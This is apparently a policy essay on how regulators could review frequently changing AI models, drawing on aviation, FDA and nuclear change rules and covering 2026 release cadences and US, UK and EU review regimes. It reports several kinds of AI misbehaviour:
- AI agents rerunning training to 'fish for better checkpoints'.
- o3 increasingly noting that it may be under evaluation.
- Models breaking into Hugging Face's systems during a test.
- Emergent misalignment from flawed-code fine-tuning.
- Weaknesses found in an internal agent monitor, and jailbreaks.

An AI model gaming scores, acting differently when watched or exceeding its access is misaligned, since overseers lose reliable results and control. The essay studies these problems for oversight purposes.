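In a 2020 report, a House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had played down MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both 737 MAX crashes. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that the FAA might require more certification work and pilot training if they presented MCAS as a new function, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing one. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the decision.

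The early version of MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also dropped a condition based on the force of the manoeuvre, so a single faulty sensor measuring the angle between the nose and the airflow could now trigger MCAS. FAA test pilots knew about the extension, but the inspector general found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing it to the agency.

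An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that information about MCAS was scattered across several documents. The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification plans for it were adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees acting for the FAA.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary still concluded in 2020 that the system of delegation was sound overall, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The FAA had also delegated findings for decades while flying became much safer. Part of the problem with MCAS was that no one reconsidered who should review it after it changed. Leaving the mild version to Boeing might have been reasonable, but the FAA engineers who could have revisited that decision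 did not know they had a reason to. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA, and restricted the delegation of findings about new critical features until the agency has checked the assumptions behind them.

### Approving the company instead of the product

The FDA has tested a more ambitious shortcut, described in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The pilot began in 2017 with nine makers of medical software. The agency appraised how well each company developed, tested and maintained its software, rather than starting with the product. Companies with good enough appraisals could get faster product reviews in return for monitoring how their products performed in use.

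FDA staff first tried this on old applications, replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Medium-length summaries left reviewers with more questions than answers. They needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. Staff then tried the approach alongside real reviews, which continued as usual.

In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the programme was not practical under existing law. Congress could fix the difficulties, some of which were administrative. The agency could not require the companies to hand over extra information, and few devices were suitable for the pilot. It also limited the pilot to nine companies because federal paperwork rules apply to requests for identical information from ten or more.

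Even under a new law, regulators would still need to look at products. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. It was not yet ready to say which low-risk devices could do without them. This is a reason to doubt that an AI developer's good reputation or well-written safety policy could replace an examination of a new model.

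The appraisals were still useful. The FDA learned more from records of how a company's processes performed over time, including defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version), than from written procedures alone. In-person appraisals were also considerably more thorough than remote ones.

### One month at an AI developer

Suppose a regulator approves an AI model together with its safeguards, and the developer makes four changes over the next month. It trains the model for two weeks with reinforcement learning on harder programming tasks. It fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples to shorten its answers. It lets its internal agents install software from the internet. It also raises the threshold at which a monitoring system flags an agent's actions, because staff are tired of false alarms.

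None of the four schemes was designed for this, so the sorting below is approximate:

| Change | Nuclear rule | Drug rule | Change control plan | Delegation, as in aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reinforcement learning run | Approval first, since a new type of accident may be possible | Approval first, or a new application | Probably outside the plan, since the developer cannot list the new abilities in advance | The regulator should keep the finding |
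| Fine-tune for shorter answers | The developer decides and records why | Annual report or 30 days' notice | Inside, if the plan describes it and the model passes the tests | The developer's authorised staff approve it |
| Permission to install software | Approval first, for the same reason as the training run | Approval first | Outside, unless the plan names this permission | The regulator should keep the finding if agents have never had such access |
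| Higher threshold for monitoring alarms | Approval first if the licence fixes the threshold or the added risk is more than minimal | Approval first to loosen it; immediate notice to tighten it | Inside only if the plan gives a range | The developer's authorised staff probably approve it |

The schemes mostly agree about the training run and the new permission, but the monitoring threshold is a harder case. An engineer could change it in a minute without altering the model, but a dangerous action that would previously have raised an alarm may then go unnoticed. Busy staff could classify such a change as routine, much as Boeing's staff played down MCAS. The drug rule probably handles it best, because the review route depends on whether the company is relaxing or tightening a control.

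Sorting the changes would still leave the regulator with many to review. Under the drug rule, three of these four changes would need prior approval. The FDA usually aims to review manufacturing changes of that kind within four months. If the developer made three such changes every month and each review took four months, about twelve would be awaiting approval at any time.

### Where the sorting fails

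The table assumes that the regulator has approved a baseline, and AI has no agreed one. Developers publish system cards, which report a model's test results and known risks, and some AI laws call for similar documents and for updates after certain changes. These mostly describe how particular versions behaved around the time of release. A reactor's safety analysis report lists the accidents that engineers have considered and explains why the plant should survive them. Without such a list, an AI developer cannot tell whether a change makes "an accident of a different type" possible. Developers would send the regulator every change or none, depending on how cautiously they read that criterion.

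A developer may have several versions of a model in use or in training at once, so it may also be unclear which one the baseline describes. The developer could approve a small change to each version and never compare the newest with the one that outsiders last examined.

The other problem is that a small change in training can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it with a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Someone who classified the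 two fine-tunes by size, or by the code the model learned to write, would have put them in the same category.

OpenAI had a milder problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update had made the model too flattering. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

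Small changes can be dangerous in medicine as well. In Australia in the late 1960s, a manufacturer replaced an inactive filler in capsules of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. Patients absorbed more of the drug from the new capsules, and some suffered overdoses. US regulators now treat a change to an inactive ingredient as major unless an exception applies. Pharmacologists know which small changes tend to matter and can measure how much of a drug reaches the blood, but AI researchers have no comparable list of risky changes and no single measurement that would show whether a small change to a model is safe.

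A defender of sorting could answer that regulators should sort AI changes mainly by test results, and never by size. The developer could write its own baseline, stating which checkpoint it uses, what its agents may do, how often the monitoring system catches planted misbehaviour, and how the model scores on a fixed set of safety tests. Software would rerun the same tests after every change. If the results stayed within agreed limits, the developer could go ahead alone; otherwise it would need an outsider's agreement. Any new permission or weaker safeguard would need that agreement regardless of the results. This is close to what Fibresolve's developers did, and much of it could take hours or days instead of months.

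It would probably work well for the permission and the monitoring threshold. Both are easy to describe, and a developer can test a monitoring system by having agents attempt forbidden actions. A baseline for the controls could also outlast several versions of the model if the developer repeats those tests for each more capable version.

It is less convincing for training. Fibresolve does one task, and doctors can eventually find out whether it was right. A general-purpose model has very many uses, and a fixed set of tests may not cover the one that has gone wrong. The model may also recognise the tests. For the fine-tune, a broad set of tests plus a few days of limited release might be an acceptable risk. The reinforcement learning run is harder to allow, because its purpose is to make the model do things the approved version could not, and the old tests are least likely to cover those things.

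## How often AI developers change their models

The number of changes a regulator would have to sort depends on how often developers make them. OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new general-purpose model roughly once a month. The software around the models changes much more often, sometimes more than once a day. There is little public evidence for describing the pace as "weekly training runs." Developers do not publish the number of runs, and a single run could be anything from months of pretraining to an afternoon's experiment.

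| What changes | Pace in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probably months between versions | Inferred from how recent each model's knowledge is |
| Reinforcement learning runs | Not public | METR has seen some data at Anthropic |
| Checkpoints | Many in each long run | Inferred from how training works |
| Fine-tunes | Occasional updates to released models; unknown number of experiments | Partly documented in release notes |
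| Tools and permissions | Up to eight software releases in a week for one product | Documented for products, not for internal agents |
| Monitoring | Not public | Single changes come to light after outside tests |
| Internal deployment | Not public | METR has seen dates at Anthropic |
| Public release | About monthly for each of two companies | Documented |

### Public releases

The interval between releases depends on what counts as a release. A reasonable rule is to count each day on which a developer first offers the general public a new numbered, general-purpose text model. Two models launched on the same day count as one release. Updates that keep the old name do not count, nor do special-purpose models such as image generators.

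By this rule, OpenAI had three releases between 29 September and 19 November 2026, according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions. The gaps between them were 27 and 22 days, a median of about 25. Including OpenAI's image, voice and cybersecurity models gives six release days and a median gap of nine days.

Anthropic's pace was similar. It launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), and Claude Sonnet 5 became the default model in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 30 June. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. The gaps between these dates are 21, 63 and 27 days, with a median of 27. The median for the two companies' gaps combined is also 27 days. Anthropic's true median is probably lower, because it launched Opus 5.5 shortly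 before Sonnet 5.5. These figures exclude Google and Meta, so they do not represent the whole industry.

Some models have more than one plausible release date. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay whose author was about to join OpenAI, says that the US government had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at first. TMTPost's *GPT-5.6背后最恐怖的真相，AI已经开始自我进化了* reported that OpenAI opened it to everyone on 9 July. A government order forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users three days after its launch.

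Upgrades to any one line of models come less often. Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists four versions of Anthropic's Opus from May 2025 to February 2026, with a median gap of 75 days. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and GPT-6.2 Sol came 49 days after GPT-6.1 Sol. Seven to twelve weeks is therefore a more realistic interval than one month for an evaluator who follows a single line.

Developers also change models without renaming them. On 10 February OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more measured tone. An update on 28 May changed GPT-5.5 Instant's style and removed its access to a shared workspace for writing and code, according to *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*, a copy of OpenAI's release notes posted by tech234a1 (2026).

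| Date in 2026 | Change | Counts as a release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Headless Mode |
| 10 February | OpenAI updates GPT-5.2 Instant | No, same name | OpenAI |
| 28 May | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5 Instant and removes a tool | No, same name | tech234a1 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Claude Marketplaces |
| 30 June | Anthropic makes Claude Sonnet 5 the default in Claude Code | Yes | Claude Marketplaces |
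| 1 July | Claude Code's helper agents start running in the background by default | No, software only | Claude Marketplaces |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 models to all users | Yes | TMTPost |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Anthropic |
| 10 September | OpenAI offers a new service for building agents | No, software only | OpenAI |
| 28 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Anthropic |
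| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | OpenAI |
| 26 October | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | endoflife.date |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Yes | endoflife.date |

Findings about an old model can remain useful after a new release, because people may keep using the old one. Programmers could still use Claude Opus 4 through Anthropic's programming interface until mid-June 2026, almost 13 months after its launch. A three-month evaluation would have come too late for the launch but would still have described a product in use. This applies less to internal deployment, because a developer's own researchers have good reason to switch to the newest model as soon as they can.

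Developers also face commercial pressure to keep releasing models. Hyperdimensional points out that they recover much of a leading model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period.

### Training and internal use

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much training a developer has done between releases. Anthropic's model comparison page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 for Fable 5 and June for Fable 5.1. Anthropic must have trained the newer version on more recent text, either by continuing to pretrain an existing model or by pretraining a new one. The change was probably much larger than a quick fine-tune, although "5.1" suggests a minor revision.

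Shorter runs are harder to count. Anthropic gave METR measurements of its pretraining and reinforcement learning, and of the computing power devoted to each, but most of these are not public. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI's help they now try far more ideas, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Many of these experiments probably involve a short training run, so the number of runs has probably risen. Weekly would then be too low an estimate for a large developer, but most of these runs would produce nothing that anyone uses.

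There are even more checkpoints, and neighbouring ones from the same run are usually very similar. An evaluator would want to test a few, especially those the developer plans to use internally, and could ignore the rest.

Changes to monitoring mostly become public by accident. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected the working system. The monitoring has therefore changed at least once, but it has no public version number that would have shown this.

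METR dated internal deployment from the day most Anthropic employees got access to a model, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others. People outside the companies don't know how long employees usually have a model before the public does. Including the recent unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

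### METR's estimate of the speed-up

An evaluator also needs to know how much more capable each new model is. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic let METR use its AI models for free. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

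METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

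That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is wider. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the early scores understated Anthropic's progress before October 2025, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

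METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of progress in training methods, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making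 models more capable.

A committee of the British parliament later asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic's agreement is some evidence for the conclusions because the company has all the data, but it is also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has some reason to want its development to look fast.

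If the estimate is right, researchers at Anthropic may be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this argument. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods used to supply half of it, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
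- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, multiplying the rate of discovery by some number through work alone takes the square of that number. With a range of two to three, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
- New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure after several months of fast progress might be about ten.

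Employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra stresses that her own number is very uncertain. But if the true figure is anywhere close, an outside evaluator might have to follow many times as much research activity to keep track of twice as much progress.

Findings about a model's capabilities would also go out of date faster, because three months of progress at the new rate equals six at the old one. METR has already had this problem. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.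 The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5.

### Can AI do the research alone?

A different experiment produced much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips. The models had to invent a training method better than a strong existing one, without internet access. Epoch then compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

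On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper but still did not fully solve the task. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several failed experiments.

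*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts.

These findings are compatible with METR's. Epoch's agents worked alone, whereas Anthropic's models work with researchers who can choose promising ideas and abandon bad ones. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Epoch's result is not evidence against a speedup in development, but it does suggest that people still make many of the important decisions, so an evaluator can learn a lot by talking to them.

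The agents' behaviour in Epoch's test also shows why the number of training runs can mislead. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better-looking score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Such reruns increase the number of training runs without producing a useful new method.

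### What a count of versions gets wrong

Counting versions overstates the burden on evaluators if most changes are small. Evaluators don't need to repeat an investigation of a developer's internal coding agents when the developer releases a new image model. Automated tests and a brief look at the results might be enough for an update like the one to GPT-5.2 Instant's tone, but they would not always be, since the overly flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 passed its automated tests.

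But a count leaves out some of the most important changes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the company shortened the list of topics, users could do more with Fable 5 even though its parameters and name had not changed. OpenAI updated the software that runs its coding agents when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and the combination completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as before on one benchmark. A tester who examined Astra without that software would have missed part of the improvement.

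Both companies announced these arrangements, but a developer can give an internal agent new permissions or raise a monitoring system's alarm threshold without publishing a release note. A count of releases also omits models that never reach the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

Suppose a developer makes 40 changes in three months. Evaluators can check 36 of them in half a day each, which takes 18 working days. The other four take 15 days each, or 60 in total, so a tenth of the changes account for about three-quarters of the work. If two of those four are internal changes without a version number, a team that waits for new versions will never start 30 days of work it ought to do, though it might appear to be keeping up.

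For reasons like these, Hyperdimensional argues that regulators should oversee the developer as a whole instead of each model. The essay also says models may one day keep learning while in use, so that their parameters change every hour or differ from one user to the next. No single checkpoint could then serve as the baseline. Regulators would have to approve how the model changes and within what limits, much as the FDA does with change control plans for medical software.

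## Reviews of AI models before release

Most outside reviews of AI still examine one model at a time, shortly before its release. No US, British or EU law requires developers to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must. American and British testers rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. The EU requires developers to assess their most capable models themselves and lets officials intervene afterwards. In June 2026, however, the US government restricted two leading models without a licensing law.

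### The American review

The government's main civilian testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the removal because it thought the announcement would conflict with a coming executive order.

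President Trump signed that order on 2 June. The length of the review had been in dispute. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 and sets out roughly these steps:

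1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its cyber capabilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

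The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no deadline for the government to report its findings. It states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. A model that was weak at hacking but likely to undermine its developer's controls might never qualify as covered.

*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to take part within days. Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Most smaller and open-source developers did not get a preview. More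 than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

Keeping the tests secret is defensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret too is less clear. Outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through the review, how long officials took, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

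### Two restricted releases

Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. That company alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

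Anthropic called the government's action overblown, and OpenAI said the approach was not sustainable. Both companies later released their models widely. Sexton complains that the government did not explain why it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 or what had changed to make the model safe.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the broader claim that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The June cases fit this description, but two cases do not establish a regular practice. From July to November, OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models about once a month. The government may have delayed some of these releases without anyone announcing it, but any such delays were probably short.

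Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional in June that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone within weeks. His complaint that nobody knew the requirements has proved more accurate.

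### A small centre with a new name

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor resigned after a few months.

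In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

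The centre would benefit from the money. It has about 30 staff, and estimates of its annual budget run from $10 million to just under $15 million. If each of the five companies with testing agreements released one model a month, and each test took four weeks, five tests would always be under way. Even if all the staff worked only on testing, there would be six people for each test. That is about half a person-year of work per test, compared with the roughly nine person-years NRC staff spent on the construction permit for the Clinch River reactor.

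### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre and, depending on the estimate, six to eight times the budget. It began in 2023 and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, some before release and some after. It examines whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether they might escape human control, and how easily users can get around the models' safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order them to delay a release.

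The institute's results suggest that testers will need more time as safeguards improve. In late 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. If the time grew by a similar factor for the next model, the search would take up most of a short testing window.

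The EU has more legal power. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training exceeding 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, or of knowing that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a model before pretraining ends. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not need the Commission's permission to release it.

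Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers should help officials respond faster once they have found a problem, but they do not speed up its discovery.

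### What starts a new review

Laws that require regular reports have to say how often, and which changes call for a new report in between.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change qualifies, as the operator of a US nuclear plant does for changes to the plant.

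SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use. Large developers must give California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. At the current pace, OpenAI or Anthropic might release three models between one summary and the next. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

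Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit. Developers upgrade a single line of models every seven to 12 weeks, so four to seven versions could appear between audits. This matters less if auditors focus on procedures, such as who may approve a release, because these probably change more slowly than the models.

The EU's Code of Practice gives the most useful definition of a material change. The code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, they send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, and the code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model is used. If a developer deliberately changes a released model, it must finish updating the report before making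 the change available. The code would therefore cover some changes that don't alter a model's name or parameters.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Regular rhythm | What starts a new duty between regular dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Framework finished in August 2026 | None | A model that reaches the classified cyber threshold |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A new or "substantially modified" model, or a serious incident |
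| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Yearly outside audit | Nothing for the audit, which follows the calendar |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the Commission has enforced the underlying law since August 2026 | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A change that materially undermines the explanation of why the risks are acceptable |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Quarterly filings on how far AI is automating the developer's research | A material change in that automation, which the developer must disclose within four business days |

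Congress has not settled on a national equivalent. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Both rely on government-licensed private auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But as Sexton points out, neither text requires anyone to decide before release whether the developer should go ahead.

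An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a hold point. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Gold found at least two major bipartisan bills moving through the House and Senate, but no general AI law had passed. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political group in favour of AI safety, predicted that one would pass within eight months.

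### How long testers get

Outsiders' access to AI models ranges from none before release to assessments of more than 20 business days, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Without early access, testers have to use the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent testers from running enough tests for reliable statistics. If they find a dangerous ability, the public already has access to it. With a few days of access before release, testers can run existing tests. With several weeks, they can also design new tests for that model, fix those that do not work and run them again.

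Testers can miss a dangerous capability if they make too few attempts to elicit it. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 20 attempts on average, testers who try 10 times have about a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). With 60 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Computers can run many attempts at once, but somebody still has to check whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because the test was broken, and a hurried team can easily mistake a failure caused by a broken test for evidence that the model is safe.

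Extra days help less if testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues consider such access enough for a minor update. For a big jump in capabilities, they suggest more technical information and some access to the model's internal workings. When the decision to release depends on the results, they suggest full access, including permission to fine-tune the model. They also want testers to keep access to old versions, so that others can repeat the work after a newer model comes out.

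The developer's staff have to supervise the testers and protect trade secrets, and a long test may interfere with the release schedule. Twenty business days is four weeks, about the typical gap between releases at OpenAI or Anthropic, so a thorough test of one model could end just as the next is due.

### What the final checkpoint does not show

Even a long test of the final checkpoint doesn't show how the model came to behave as it does. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI examined checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3 and measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. It did so in 2% of cases early in the run and in more than 20% later.

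A tester with only the final checkpoint would see the 20% but not the tenfold rise before it. If the model also behaved better at the end, the tester could not easily tell whether training had improved its behaviour or only its ability to spot tests. Earlier checkpoints would help, because the tester could compare behaviour before and after the model began to mention evaluations so often. The comparison would still be inconclusive, since the model's abilities changed over the same period. The true figures could also be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

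Testing a checkpoint from the middle of training is no substitute for testing the final one, because further training might change the behaviour that outside testers measured. But a developer could give testers plenty of time with a checkpoint sent six weeks before release, while they might get only a few days with the final one.

Models can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and Anthropic and Meta later reported similar incidents. Even a perfect review just before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents. Assessments during training might catch such problems sooner, but they require much closer access than most pre-release testers get.

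### Should review before release be mandatory?

Sexton thinks review before release should be mandatory and that a model that fails should stay off the market. He argues that a company can abandon a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, and that a government without a proper procedure will improvise, as it did with Fable 5. He wants an independent evaluator, either CAISI or a licensed private auditor, to decide before each launch whether the model is safe to release. Either way, he would give CAISI at least $100 million a year, seven to 10 times its current funding.

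He compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison is weaker for cars, because a new model needs a government certificate for its emissions before it goes on sale, but not for its safety. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some cars and can order recalls. This system may be a better guide for AI than drug approval, which depends on years of trials, but it requires standards, and AI has few.

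The Fable 5 case also supports Sexton's proposal only in part. It shows why the government needs a clear procedure, but the company that found the jailbreak reported it after the launch. Reviewers might have missed it too, especially in a short window. A mandatory review with no quick way to act on later discoveries would leave much of the problem unsolved. Sexton accepts this and wants checks to continue after release. He also wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and as reversible as possible.

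Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum requirements for each developer's safety framework, and government examiners would test models and inspect the company's practices. The rules would cover internal deployment as well as public release. They would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun or completed a training run of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. ARI admits this measure is imperfect because better methods may let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

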